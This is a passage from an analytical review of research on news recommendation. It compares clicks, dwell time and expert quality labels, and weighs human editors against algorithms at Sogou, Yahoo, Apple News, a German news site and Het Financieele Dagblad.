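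Social networks show a similar gap. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, studied more than 10 million posts with news links on seven networks. They scored the linked sites by combining ratings from fact-checkers, journalists and academics. A user's links to the lowest-quality sites drew about 7% more likes and reshares than the same user's links to the highest-quality ones. Lower-quality links did better on all seven networks, including Mastodon, which has no engagement-based ranking. High-quality news still received far more engagement in total because people posted much more of it.

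A recommender that learns from clicks reproduces this gap. In the laboratory, low-quality articles made up 30% of the headlines and received 33% of the clicks. With the same mix of headlines, but the click-through rates in Sogou's logs, low-quality articles would receive 44% of the clicks.

The headlines are the most likely reason for the extra clicks. Crowd workers used a four-point scale to rate how strongly each headline tempted them to click, and low-quality articles averaged 2.16, compared with 1.61 for high-quality ones. Part of this difference comes from the quality ratings themselves, because the experts had marked articles down for exaggerated headlines.

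Neighbouring articles also seem to have affected clicks. Just after a low-quality article, participants clicked on 40% of low-quality headlines and 31% of high-quality ones. Just after a high-quality article, they clicked on 28% and 29%, so low-quality headlines no longer had an advantage. Lu and colleagues suggest that a headline's salience depends on what surrounds it. But if contrast were the explanation, low-quality headlines should have done best after high-quality articles, where they did worst. The groups are small, so the pattern could be due to chance.

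### Readers' opinions before and after reading

Participants' opinions moved towards the experts' once they had read the articles. The correlation between the expert label and liking was 0.15 at the click, 0.33 after reading and 0.31 at the end of the list. The first figure is probably a little low because the researchers asked for that rating only on articles that participants had chosen to open. Participants had already skipped headlines they expected to dislike, so their ratings varied less, which weakens the correlation.

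Low quality disappointed participants most in the topics they cared about. In their favourite topics, their final ratings averaged 2.5 out of 5 for low-quality articles and 3.5 for high-quality ones. In their least favourite topics, the averages were 2.6 and 3.2. Low-quality articles also got clearly more clicks than high-quality ones, except in the least favourite topics, where quality made almost no difference.

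The main conflict in this experiment was between the participants' clicks and their own later opinions. The experts' labels agreed better with the later opinions, though not closely. The correlation was 0.33, so the label accounts for about 11% of the variation in liking. This share is low partly because a two-value label can't closely follow a five-point rating.

Bad articles also do harm that a click count doesn't measure. *Effects of User Negative Experience in Mobile News Streaming* (2019) used logs from a commercial news app in which users had reported bad experiences with particular articles. After such an experience, users spent less time reading and left the app sooner.

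### How far readers and experts agree on quality

Participants rated how much they liked the articles and, separately, how good they thought the articles were. The researchers compared the average quality ratings with the expert labels using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.50 for content and 0.47 for the match between headline and article. For example, if readers and experts had each called 70% of articles good, they would agree on 58% by chance, and a kappa of 0.50 would mean that they agreed on 79%.

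The participants' quality ratings may partly reflect how much they liked the articles. Ratings of quality and liking had a correlation of 0.82, and people gave both just after reading. Someone who enjoyed an article may have rated it higher on everything.

An earlier German experiment avoided this problem by controlling the articles. The European Journalism Observatory's *How Recipients Judge the Quality of News* (2013) describes how researchers at Ilmenau University of Technology wrote a good and a bad version of one story. They showed more than 3,000 people one of the versions, in the style of either the broadsheet *Süddeutsche Zeitung* or the tabloid *Bild*. Readers were fairly good at judging whether the story contained the essential facts and whether it was impartial, and education made no difference. They were poor at judging accuracy, because that required already knowing the subject.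 The newspaper's brand also strongly influenced their ratings.

Reputation may explain why agreement looks much better when people judge whole outlets. Reuters Institute's *Are news outlets viewed in the same way by experts* compares experts' ratings of accuracy with public trust for 226 European outlets and finds a correlation of 0.78. The scores are averages over many people, so individual differences largely cancel out. According to the factsheet, experts and the public may also share the same assumptions about well-known brands. A recommender has to choose between articles, often from the same outlet, so the Tsinghua figures are more relevant to it.

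Which experts set the standard also matters. In *Investigating "Who" in the Crowdsourcing of News Credibility* (Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), lay raters judged the credibility of 50 articles on climate science. Their scores were closer to those of journalists than to those of climate scientists.

### Behaviour after the click

After opening an article, participants spent longer on high-quality ones (*d* = 0.42, on a logarithmic scale), read a larger share of them (*d* = 0.85), and scrolled back more often to look at something again. These effects are substantial compared with the click difference of 0.10, which favoured low-quality articles.

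Part of the reason is that participants liked the high-quality articles more. But even among articles they said they liked, they spent longer on the high-quality ones (*d* = 0.36) and read much more of them (*d* = 1.19). Among articles they disliked, the difference in dwell time was small and not significant, but they still read a larger share of the high-quality ones. Unexpectedly, participants moved more slowly through the part they read of low-quality articles, so a system that treated slow reading as a sign of interest would have been wrong.

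If readers like good articles more and also behave differently on them whether or not they like them, the same visit should mean different things on different articles. Lu and colleagues built this into a model for estimating whether someone liked an article. Let $L$ be 1 if the reader liked it and 0 if not, $B$ a measure of behaviour such as dwell time, and $Q$ the expert label. By Bayes' rule,

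$$P(L=1\mid B,Q)=\frac{p(B\mid L=1,Q)\,P(L=1\mid Q)}{\sum_{l\in\{0,1\}}p(B\mid L=l,Q)\,P(L=l\mid Q)}$$

The term $P(L=1\mid Q)$ is the share of articles of quality $Q$ that readers like. The term $p(B\mid L,Q)$ describes how common the observed behaviour is for each combination of liking and quality, and the model fits a normal curve to each combination. The baseline model is the same formula without $Q$, and the 30-second rule is a crude version of the baseline.

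Suppose, with invented numbers, that two thirds of the clicked articles are high-quality, and that readers like 60% of those and 30% of the rest, or 50% overall. Suppose also that one-minute visits are 1.5 times as common on liked articles as on disliked ones, whatever their quality. For a one-minute visit, the baseline multiplies even odds by 1.5, which gives a 60% chance that the reader liked the article. With the quality label, the chance is 69% for a high-quality article and 39% for a low-quality one, so the same visit length would count as a success for the first and a failure for the second.

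The authors tested how well both models predicted participants' ratings at the end of each list, counting 4 or 5 out of 5 as liking. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a model scores a liked article above a disliked one.

| Behaviour | Without expert label | With expert label |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | 62.3% | 65.3% |
| Share of article read | 63.8% | 64.9% |
| Reading speed | 44.9% | 61.4% |
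| Changes of scroll direction | 59.0% | 64.8% |
| Number of scroll intervals | 61.1% | 67.1% |
| Time the headline was on screen | 57.8% | 62.5% |

The label improved every estimate. The paper describes all the gains as significant and singles out the one for the share of the article read, but that gain was the smallest and is marked as not significant in the paper's own results. The test also lacks an obvious comparison, a model that uses only the expert label. The reading-speed result suggests how such a model would do. Speed alone was worse than guessing, so most of the 61.4% for speed and the label together probably comes from the label. If so, knowing which articles the experts approved of was about as informative as knowing how long a person had spent on each one, and combining the two added a few points.

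### Dwell time as a substitute for the experts

Expert labels are expensive, so the researchers also tested whether they could infer the labels from reading behaviour. When the same person had read two articles, the one they read more of was the better article 80% of the time, and the one with the longer dwell time was better 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The results were much weaker for single visits. Of the 631 clicks, 422 were on high-quality articles, so labelling every article high quality would have been right 66.9% of the time. The best cut-off for dwell time was right 67.5% of the time, which is only four more visits. The share of the article read, with a cut-off at 74%, was right 70.8% of the time, or 25 more visits than labelling everything high quality. Even these small gains are optimistic estimates, because the cut-offs were chosen and tested on the same data.

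A news service could combine hundreds of visits to each article, which would even out the differences between fast and slow readers. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Quality-aware News Recommendation*, do this without expert labels. They add one to the number of seconds in each visit, take the base-2 logarithm and round it down, so a 3-second visit counts as 2 and a 200-second visit as 7. An article's quality score is the average of these values across its visits. They trained a recommender to favour articles with high scores and tested it on data from Microsoft News. Its top five recommendations included about a quarter fewer articles from the bottom 5% by quality score than those of the best earlier system, and it predicted clicks just as well.

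The test used the same score that the system was trained to raise, so it shows that the training worked but not that an editor would prefer the results. Averaging over readers also does not remove the effect of article length, so if good articles tend to be longer, the score partly measures length.

### Fourteen aspects of quality at Yahoo News

*Linguistic Benchmarks of Online News Article Quality* (Arapakis, Peleja and colleagues, 2016), an earlier study of Yahoo News, reports an average of 718 words for high-quality articles and 214 for low-quality ones. These averages may be rough, because the spread around them is too wide to fit the paper's stated limits of 150 to 800 words. Lu and colleagues did not adjust dwell time for length, so a similar difference in their sample could account for some of the longer visits. It would not explain why people read a larger share of each good article,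 since short articles are easier to finish.

The Tsinghua labels mainly separate articles with serious defects from acceptable ones, and few editors would disagree about a violent story with a false headline. The three experts agreed each label in discussion, so there is no measure of how often they differed at first. The Yahoo study also graded degrees of quality. Ten judges with backgrounds in journalism, media monitoring or computational linguistics scored 561 articles from 1 to 5, and one of the paper's authors scored each article separately. The two scores were identical 62% of the time. Only 84 articles scored 4 or 5 for overall quality, while 298 were in the middle and 179 scored 1 or 2.

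The judges also scored 14 aspects of each article, which the team had chosen after talking to editors and journalists.

| Aspect | High score means | Correlation with overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Covers the topic in enough detail | 0.70 |
| Fluency | Sentences and paragraphs follow logically | 0.66 |
| Richness | Varied, interesting vocabulary | 0.63 |
| Referencing | Refers to outside sources | 0.52 |
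| Attractiveness | Headline arouses curiosity | 0.52 |
| Conciseness | Keeps to the theme without repetition | 0.47 |
| Formality | Formal words, correct grammar | 0.47 |
| Novelty | Tells the average reader something new | 0.41 |
| Popularity | Topic would interest many people | 0.41 |
| Descriptiveness | Headline reflects the article | 0.37 |
| Technicality | Takes effort and prior knowledge | 0.30 |
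| Sentimentality | Strong feeling, positive or negative | 0.27 |
| Subjectivity | More opinion than fact | 0.23 |
| Polarity | More positive than negative | 0.05 |

In the Yahoo data, attractive headlines tended to appear on high-quality articles, whereas on Sogou tempting headlines tended to appear on low-quality ones. The articles may explain the difference, since Sogou's feed contained more crude material, and arousing curiosity about a sound story is good craft. The scoring method may also explain it, because at Yahoo the same person scored the headline and the article, so a good impression of one could raise the score of the other. The Tsinghua team had separate crowd workers score the headlines. The correlation between attractiveness and descriptiveness was only 0.13, so headlines that arouse curiosity were only slightly more likely than others to be honest.

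Completeness and fluency had high correlations, and *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (2025) still cites them as the strongest indicators of perceived quality. But Arapakis and colleagues recorded no reader behaviour, so their study can't show which of the 14 aspects engagement metrics capture. Even "popularity" is a judge's guess at audience size. A related study of 13,319 Yahoo News articles, summarised on the web page *Modelling news article quality*, found that an article's content alone is a poor guide to how popular it will be.

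The 14 aspects don't include importance. A three-sentence flood warning would score badly on completeness and richness even if every editor would lead with it.

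## Apple News: stories chosen by editors and by an algorithm

Editors show how important they think a story is mainly by where they place it. In 2019, the main screen of Apple News, the app that comes installed on iPhones, showed five Top Stories picked by Apple's editors above a list of Trending Stories picked by an algorithm. This made the editors' choices easy to compare with the algorithm's. Both lists drew on dozens of publishers, and Apple said more than 85 million people used the app each month. *Auditing News Curation Systems* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2019) compared the two lists over two months.

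### One simulated phone

The Northwestern University researchers first checked whether everyone saw the same trending list. Apple provided no way to download the list, so they paid crowd workers to open the app at the same moment and send a screenshot. They compared 83 screenshots with the list on a simulated iPhone that had no reading history. The average overlap was 97%, and the few headlines that differed had all been on the simulated phone's previous list, so some workers' phones had probably been slow to update. Setting a simulated phone's location to each of the 50 state capitals didn't change the list either.

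One simulated phone could therefore represent the whole country. From 9 March to 9 May 2019, a program repeatedly opened the app and copied the link to every story, collecting 1,268 Top Stories and 3,144 Trending Stories. The Top Stories, chosen by editors, stayed up for an average of 7.2 hours, and the Trending Stories for 2.9 hours.

To measure how widely each list spread its choices, the researchers used the Shannon index. If $p_s$ is the share of a list's stories that come from source $s$, and the list uses $S$ sources in all, then

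$$H=-\sum_{s=1}^{S}p_s\ln p_s,\qquad J=\frac{H}{\ln S}$$

The evenness score $J$ is 1 when every source appears equally often and falls towards 0 as one source dominates. The quantity $e^H$ is the number of equally common sources that would produce the same index $H$. It is about 21 for Trending Stories and about 33 for Top Stories.

| | Top Stories (editors) | Trending Stories (algorithm) |
|---|---|---|
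| Stories collected | 1,268 | 3,144 |
| Different sources | 87 | 83 |
| Evenness, $J$ | 0.780 | 0.689 |
| Share from the most common source | 9.8% | 16.1% |
| Share from the top three sources | 23.7% | 45.2% |
| Share from the top ten sources | 55.7% | 74.8% |

CNN, Fox News and *People* magazine supplied nearly half of the algorithm's trending list. The editors chose the *Washington Post* most often, and used regional papers such as the *Miami Herald* and the *Baltimore Sun* when a story warranted it. The algorithm selected no regional sources in two months, but it did select a website about money run by one man.

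The editors did better than the algorithm, but the algorithm did poorly. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Study: Apple News's human editors prefer a few major newsrooms* (2018) counted the recommendations in 78 of Apple's American newsletters, which the editors also compiled. The *New York Times* appeared 47 times, and regional outlets supplied under 4% of the articles, even counting *New York* magazine as regional.

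### Celebrities and policy

To compare the subjects of the stories, Bandy and Diakopoulos looked for two- and three-word phrases that appeared much more often in one list's headlines than in the other's. The trending list's phrases included "Kate Middleton", "Justin Bieber", "found dead" and "Florida man", an internet joke about strange news from Florida. The editors' phrases included "measles cases", "Affordable Care Act", "border wall" and "Brexit deal".

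This contrast is real but probably exaggerated. The method looks for phrases that separate two lists, so it would find a contrast even between lists that were mostly alike. The researchers did not sort the stories into hard and soft news and report the share of each. The most common of the editors' distinctive phrases, "attorney general", appeared only 16 times in two months of headlines, and another was "Avengers: Endgame". The most distinctive trending phrase was "Donald Trump", which appeared 65 times and referred to someone who was both a celebrity and the president.

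Nobody outside Apple knew what the algorithm was optimising. It probably didn't just count views, although the word "trending" suggests popularity. The editors' picks regularly received more than a million visits each, according to *The journalists making the calls behind the Apple News app*, a 2018 New York Times report in The Irish Times. If views alone decided the trending list, many of those picks should have reappeared on it, yet "Brexit deal" and "Kim Jong Un" never appeared in its headlines. Apple may have excluded the editors' picks, or the algorithm may have looked for sudden rises in interest. Apple also shared no data on what people read, so the audit has no engagement metric to compare with the editors' choices.

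The two lists had different jobs as well. An app that has just shown its readers five important stories gains little by repeating them further down the screen, and Apple's staff may have wanted something lighter there. If so, the celebrity stories reflect a decision about the layout of the page as much as the tastes of readers or the workings of an algorithm. The audit is good evidence that the two lists differed in their sources, and some evidence that they differed in subject. It gives no support to the stronger claim that an algorithm in charge of the whole screen would have filled it with Kate Middleton. (Newspapers have since run randomised comparisons of editors and algorithms, which are better suited to that question.)

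Apple News has become more personal since then, so a single simulated phone could no longer represent everyone's feed. In a privacy notice dated March 2026, Apple describes a Today feed that highlights stories from a reader's favourite channels and topics, with recommendations that draw on the reading history stored on the device. Editors still host an audio briefing on the day's top stories and pick articles for Apple's newsletters. Readers in some countries can ask for a personalised newsletter, for which software on the phone groups them with thousands of people who have similar interests.

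### The news gap

Newspapers' own websites allow a cleaner comparison, because the home page and the "most viewed" list draw on the same articles and everyone knows that the list counts clicks. Pablo Boczkowski, a communication scholar also at Northwestern, began making such comparisons in Argentina. He explains in *The Divergent Online News Preferences of Journalists and Readers* (2010) that he took the first ten stories on each home page, reading from left to right and top to bottom, as the journalists' choice, and the ten most-viewed stories as the readers' choice.

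To study imitation between newsrooms, he first compared three leading Argentine sites. Among journalists' choices, 52% of the events in one site's top ten also appeared in another's, compared with 36% for the hard news on readers' lists. Almost 59% of the stories chosen by journalists at more than one site were about public affairs (politics, business, economics or international affairs), compared with 32% of those popular with readers at more than one site.

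Later studies directly compared journalists' and readers' story choices at individual news sites. At four American sites, public affairs made up a larger share of the journalists' list than of the readers' list, by 13 to 17 percentage points. At 11 newspapers in Western Europe and Latin America, the average difference was 19 points, ranging from 9 at *Clarín* in Buenos Aires to 30 at the *Guardian*. Conservative papers had about the same gap as centrist and liberal ones. In a list of ten stories, 13 points is little more than one story and 30 points is three, so readers and editors disagreed about only part of the list.

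Boczkowski and Limor Peer worried that journalists and readers were influencing each other's choices, since readers click on what they see first and journalists try to guess what readers will like. They repeated the American analysis without the stories that appeared on both lists, and the gap grew by an average of 19 points. Boczkowski took this to mean that the two groups would differ much more without this influence. But removing shared stories widens any existing gap, whether or not either group influenced the other. Suppose that six of the journalists' ten stories and four of the readers' ten are about public affairs, a gap of 20 points. If five stories appear on both lists, removing them takes the same number of public-affairs stories from each. The difference is still two stories, but now out of five, so the gap becomes 40 points.

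The original gap doesn't depend on that step, and Boczkowski thought it unlikely that the web had created it. He quotes the sociologist Robert Park, who noticed decades earlier that journalists want to print what is edifying while readers want what is interesting. Owners could afford this difference when newspapers were sold as a bundle, because someone who bought the paper for the football also paid for the foreign correspondent, and nobody could count how many people read either. This makes the news gap a good example of a standing gap. In these studies, editors laid out the pages and the most-viewed lists recorded which stories readers viewed most.

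### Elections, crises and a newspaper with almost no gap

The size of the gap can change with political events. Boczkowski and Eugenia Mitchelstein expanded the research into a book, *The News Gap* (2013), which covers more than 50,000 stories from 20 sites in seven countries. In a review of the book, Svenja Ottovordemgentschenfelde describes two case studies from 2008, the American presidential election and a political crisis in Argentina. In both, the gap narrowed considerably as readers turned to public affairs, and readers' choices changed more than journalists' did.

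Such narrowing is common, though not universal. Diez-Gracia and Sánchez-García (2025), in *When digital audiences disregard the journalistic agenda*, reviewed 25 studies and concluded that all of them confirmed a gap. Six found that it shrinks in periods of crisis or intense politics, and in a few studies it disappeared or reversed, with audiences more interested in public affairs than the editors who chose the front page. But Mitchelstein and colleagues, in *The News Gap in Argentina*, followed seven sites for seven months around the 2015 presidential election and found that a significant gap persisted. The agreement among the 25 studies may partly reflect how they were found. The reviewers searched for names such as "news gap" and "choice gap", which a researcher who found no gap would have had less reason to use.

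*Supply and Demand* (Robertson, 2016), a thesis about the *New Zealand Herald* website, does use the name, but it found little difference between editors' and readers' choices. The top stories on the home page matched the stories with the most page views in 62.9% of cases. Editors and readers both chose more sport than anything else and gave politics only moderate attention. Over the course of a day, both shifted towards softer news, and the small difference between them shrank further.

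The *Herald*'s editors may have chosen stories partly by their clicks, since its journalists used software that tracked readers' behaviour and the paper was under heavy commercial pressure to raise its traffic. A story's position also affects how many clicks it gets. The small gap between the home page and the most-viewed list therefore does not show that the *Herald*'s readers had unusually civic tastes, or that clicks were a good guide to what its editors valued. If editors promote whatever readers are clicking on, the gap closes because the editors have stopped making a separate judgement. Comparing the two lists can measure disagreement only where editors still choose some stories independently of traffic figures.

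The choice of engagement metric also affects how large the gap between editors and readers appears. *The news gap in the «triple digital agenda»* (Diez-Gracia and Sánchez-García, 2022) compared one newspaper's front page with what its web readers opened and what its users selected on social networks. Web readers were drawn more to soft news and clickbait, while the selection on social networks was closer to the front page. People may share a serious article because they want others to read it, or because they want to appear to have read it themselves.

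### Whose judgement should count

All of these studies measure how far editors and readers differ, but none can establish which group is wrong. Many people would say the editors are, on the grounds that readers know what they want, their clicks record it, and professionals who rank a trade agreement above the football are imposing their own taste. The political version of this complaint has now reached regulators. In February 2026 the chairman of the FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, warned Apple that favouring or suppressing news outlets for their politics could break the law if it contradicted the app's terms of service or misled consumers. He added that the agency was not the "speech police", as Fortune (2026) reported.

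He was responding to a count by the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog group. According to Joseph Wulfsohn of Fox News, the group examined 620 stories that Apple News featured in January 2026 and found 440 from outlets rated left-leaning, 180 from centrist outlets and none from right-leaning ones. *Apple News is (again) accused of promoting left-leaning media outlets* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in November, under Apple's new chief executive, the group counted 11 right-leaning stories out of 504.

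The Northwestern audit had no political purpose, but some of its figures fit this complaint. Fox News supplied 15.9% of the trending list in 2019. It was not among the editors' ten most-used sources, so its share of Top Stories was at most 3.7%. Apple had said a year earlier that as many people on the app read traditionally right-leaning publications as left-leaning ones. But Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat, appeared in 12 trending headlines and in none of the editors' headlines, so the editors were not simply promoting the left. Showing political bias would also require comparing the articles that Apple's editors accepted with the ones they turned down, and nobody has done that. Even so, zero out of 620 is too lopsided to dismiss, whatever the reason. A recommender trained on these editors' choices would learn their preference for certain outlets along with their sense of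 what matters.

Agreement among editors is also weaker evidence of a story's importance when they follow one another than when they reach the same view separately. The New York Times reporter watched Lauren Kern, then the editor-in-chief of Apple News, choose a lead story with her deputy. National news sites were all leading with a lawsuit against Harvard, and the deputy called this a good proxy for the story's importance. Their three colleagues in New York had compiled the morning's candidates partly by going through other outlets' home pages. Editors therefore use a proxy too, in this case the choices of other editors. The 52% overlap between the Argentine sites may also partly reflect journalists watching their competitors.

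Clicks are also an imperfect record of what people want. A most-viewed list shows which individual stories got the most views, but those stories may not be about the subjects people read most. Suppose a site publishes 40 political stories with 10,000 views each and five celebrity stories with 30,000 views each. The five most-viewed stories are all about celebrities, but politics has 73% of the views. On real sites, politics rarely has such a large share. In the Swedish comparison, public affairs had a small share of all page views too, so readers' limited interest in it isn't just a product of top-ten lists.

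A Reuters Institute study offers another reason why important stories get few clicks. Researchers gave 24 people around Oxford 36 cards with real headlines and asked them to arrange the cards by how likely they were to read each story and explain their choices. Several skipped important stories because they already knew about them. One woman said she didn't need to click on election stories because elections were all over the television and radio. A story about a strange animal or a footballer's trousers is usually new to everyone who sees it. Participants admitted to reading trivia but were clear about which stories were trivial. The study concludes that journalists should trust their instincts over the "unreliable seismograph" of most-read lists.

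That conclusion goes a little further than 24 interviews can support. People talking to a researcher about the news have a reason to sound serious. The same applies to the survey the study cites, in which 47% of British respondents in 2017 said they were very or extremely interested in political news and only 18% in entertainment and celebrity news. The Tsinghua experiment, in which readers' opinions moved towards the experts' once they had read the articles, offers better evidence. But the experts there were judging whether an article was honest and well made, and a reader can agree with an editor that a report on pensions is excellent without wanting to read it.

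Robertson's thesis opens with a case from 2015, when a New Zealand television channel cancelled *Campbell Live*, a current affairs programme that had lost much of its audience to a lighter rival. The ratings recovered only after people protested in the streets. People can sensibly want a programme to exist without watching it most evenings, just as they want a fire station nearby, so their choice to watch something else didn't necessarily show how much they valued it. They benefit when scrutiny makes officials behave better, and viewing figures don't record that benefit.

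Boczkowski makes this kind of argument when he compares public affairs news to a nutrient that democracy needs. Ottovordemgentschenfelde objects that Boczkowski and Mitchelstein assume a classic liberal picture of the press and play down the commercial pressures on what journalists supply. The political scientist John Zaller had argued earlier, in *A New Standard of News Quality* (2003), that critics of soft news hold citizens to an unrealistic standard that democracy can do without. He proposed that news should work like a burglar alarm, so that people can get on with their lives and pay attention when something is wrong. The gap narrowed in 2008, roughly as his theory would predict, which suggests that a reader who clicks on sport in a quiet week hasn't given up on politics.

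Alarms have to be reliable, though, and W. Lance Bennett replied to Zaller that much alarming news is false, with dramatic coverage of problems that are minor or don't exist. Apple's editors did better than the algorithms in at least one case. After a gunman killed two people at a video game tournament in Florida in 2018, Google News, Facebook and Twitter carried headlines saying that he hated President Trump. Kern had told her staff to distrust early reports about such killers' motives, so Apple featured stories that left out the claim, which turned out within days to be false. She also passed over an ABC News report on the Russia investigation that ABC later retracted, although ABC maintains that the version it offered Apple did not contain the error. Apple chose to give a reporter these examples, and nobody has counted the true stories that its editors held back. But clicks can't measure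 whether a claim is likely to be true, because readers click before they could know.

Under Zaller's theory, editors also have work to do between alarms. Readers who turn to politics in a crisis need reporters who already understand the central bank or the electoral commission. A newsroom has to keep those reporters on their subjects through the quiet months, when hardly anyone opens their articles and an editor guided by monthly clicks would move them to sport.

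## Personalised ranking against editors at three newspapers

Apple's editors and its algorithm filled different parts of the screen. A fairer comparison uses a single position on the page and chooses at random whether an editor or an algorithm fills it each time. *The Editor and the Algorithm*, a working paper by Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021), describes such an experiment, which a large German news site ran from December 2017 to May 2018.

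### One position on a German homepage

The site had more than 20 million visitors a month and no paywall, and it earned most of its money from advertising. Its editors kept about 80 articles on the homepage, one below another in an order they chose. Each time someone opened the page, software randomly showed either the editors' order or a version in which the first three articles stayed in place and an algorithm chose the fourth from everything below them, typically moving an article up by ten places. The same person could see different versions on different visits, so the researchers could compare each reader's behaviour under both. They collected about 155 million visits in just over 20 weeks.

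The algorithm, adapted from one that Google engineers had developed for Google News, did not score individual articles. It estimated how likely a reader was to click on each of several hundred narrow categories, and then took an article from the category with the highest estimate. In simplified form, the score of category $j$ for reader $i$ was

$$\text{score}(i,j)=p_j\times\frac{N_i\,r_{ij}+G}{N_i+G}$$

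where $p_j$ is the category's share of everyone's recent clicks, $N_i$ is the number of clicks in the reader's history, $r_{ij}$ is how many times more often she clicks on that category than readers in general do, and $G$ is a constant. For a reader with no history the fraction equals 1, so she gets whatever is popular at the moment. Suppose $G$ is 10 and she clicks on tennis three times as often as other people. After 10 clicks the fraction is $(30+10)/20=2$. After 90 clicks it is 2.8, and it can never pass 3, so most of what the system can learn about her taste for tennis comes early.

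### Regular readers and strangers

The fourth position got about 2.8 clicks per hundred visits. When Claussen and colleagues compared each reader's visits under the two versions, the algorithm's choice got about 4% more clicks than the editor's. But in a plain comparison of all visits, it got 1.1% fewer.

The two figures differ because the 4% comes from comparing readers with themselves, which requires at least two visits from each. It leaves out about 17 million visits, mostly or entirely by people who appear in the data only once. For both figures to be right, the algorithm must have received about 1.1 fewer clicks per hundred visits than the editors among these people. That is plausible, since the working paper's estimate for readers with no history is a loss of 0.8. The 4% is therefore a gain among people who came back, and the editors did slightly better across everyone who opened the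 page.

The algorithm's performance against the editor depended on how much personal history it had. For readers with up to three earlier visits, the editor's choice got more clicks. The algorithm's choice got more from about five visits, and its lead reached 18.5% at 50 visits, after which further data added little. Without any history, the algorithm matched the editor only for readers whose tastes were close to the average. This makes sense because the editors' order and the list of currently popular articles are both guesses about an average reader.

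A coding error showed how quickly the personal data went stale. The code fixed the year of the reading history at 2017, so from New Year's Day 2018 the system received no new data about any reader, and nobody noticed for six days. Over that period the algorithm's choices got 11% fewer clicks than the editor's. The deficit grew daily, although it was smaller for readers with long histories.

Editors also did better when the news was surprising. On the 20% of days when clicks on at least one popular subject were unusually high, the algorithm's 4% lead became a deficit of about 3%. When German athletes won Olympic gold medals, the algorithm's version got fewer sport clicks than the editors', but on days of surprising political news during that winter's coalition talks, it lost only part of its lead in politics. An editor can tell that a resignation matters before anyone has clicked on it, whereas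 the system updated its predictions once a day. Experience also seems to help, as Kizielewicz (2023) reports in *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?* that the more experienced editors did better against the algorithm than their less experienced colleagues.

Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) estimate in the *Management Science* version of *The Editor and the Algorithm* that the best combination of editors and algorithm would raise clicks by up to 13%. They recommend relying on editors when there is too little data about a reader. They calculated the 13% from their experimental results, and no one has tested the combined system.

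The working paper estimates a modest gain of about $18,000 a month in extra advertising revenue, compared with $7,200 for employing a data scientist. This estimate assumes that the whole site would gain as much as the fourth position did, which is a large extrapolation because that position received only 3% of the site's clicks.

Like Yahoo's tests of dwell time, the experiment scored everything on readers' behaviour. The site's editors and the algorithm had much the same aim, since the editors watched their traffic figures closely and the mix of subjects they put on the homepage followed the mix that readers clicked on. If an editor had put a pensions ruling fourth knowing that few people would open it, that choice would have counted as a mistake.

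It is also unclear how the researchers chose their analyses. *The Editor vs. the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2019), the experiment's entry in the American Economic Association's trial registry, names clicks as the main outcome, but it dates from June 2019, a year after the experiment ended. A registration made before the data came in would have been more useful, because the sign of the average effect depends on whether one compares readers with themselves.

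### A narrower fourth position

The working paper includes one measure that an editor might care about for its own sake, the variety of what each person read. It uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists normally apply to market shares. The index is $\sum_k s_k^2$, where $s_k$ is the share of a reader's clicks on subject $k$. It equals 1 for someone who reads about only one subject and 0.5 for someone who divides her clicks equally between two.

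Personalisation raised the index by about 0.05 from an average of roughly 0.75, or about 6%. For a reader who clicks only on politics and sport, that is like going from an 85/15 split to 89/11. The narrowing was greater for frequent visitors and for people who had read narrowly before the experiment.

This trade-off is better tested than most. The researchers randomly assigned readers to the two versions and measured variety in the same way under both, so the fall in variety is an effect of optimising for clicks. But the index covers only clicks on the fourth position, and an algorithm that fills that position with each person's favourite category was almost certain to reduce variety there. The finding doesn't show whether people's reading across the rest of the site also became narrower.

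### Broader reading at *Het Financieele Dagblad*

A Dutch financial newspaper got the opposite result. *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (Lu, Dumitrache and Graus, 2020) reports two studies of the recommender at *Het Financieele Dagblad*, with just over 1,200 readers in total. Like Yahoo's ranking model, the recommender used gradient-boosted decision trees. It learned each night from the past week's clicks and scored individual articles on 60 features, such as subject tags, authors and how closely the text resembled what the reader had read before.

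For the first study, the team followed 115 readers through August, when the recommender was new, and compared each reader's top five recommendations with the five articles that editors highlighted at the top of the front page. They measured variety by taking every pair of articles in a list and averaging how different the two were:

$$D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\text{sim}(i,j)\bigr)$$

Here $\text{sim}(i,j)$ is the similarity of two articles, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The team calculated $D$ separately for sections, tags, authors and wording. They also calculated it for the articles people read each day, in August and in the month before the recommender launched.

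| Variety by | Editors' five | Recommended five | Read in July | Read in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Tags | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authors | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Wording | 0.115 | 0.136 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The recommended lists covered more sections than the editors' lists but fewer authors, because the model had learned to rely on readers' favourite writers. In August, readers' choices became more varied by section, tag and author, and slightly less varied in wording.

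The lists are good evidence of what the recommender offered, but the change in reading is harder to attribute to it. There was no control group without the recommender in August, when the news was different and traffic on the site is usually low. The newspaper had also invited its most active readers to take part, and it changed how it displayed the recommendations several times during the month. Any of these could have moved the figures by a few hundredths.

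### Re-ranking for "dynamism"

The second study was a randomised test of an editorial value. In discussions, the newspaper's journalists, developers and data scientists had identified two values that seemed both important and feasible: the recommender should offer fresh news, and it should be able to surprise people. The team chose the first, partly because it was less likely to give readers bad recommendations.

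They called it dynamism. In the first study it had meant the share of a list that was new since the previous version. By that measure the editors replaced about 32% of their five articles at each update, while the recommendations had changed by only 16% at the same moments. But a ranking formula needs a score for each article, so for the second study the team used the time of publication. For an article published $h$ hours after the start of the test,

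$$\text{Dyn}=1-\frac{1}{1+\log(1+h)}$$

The final score was half this number and half the model's prediction that the reader would click.

Oddly, the formula counts hours from the start of the test rather than back from the present, so the bonus for being a day newer shrinks as the test goes on. Using natural logarithms, an article published 48 hours into the test scores 0.033 more than one published at 24 hours. By the tenth and last day, an article published at 240 hours scores only 0.003 more than one published at 216.

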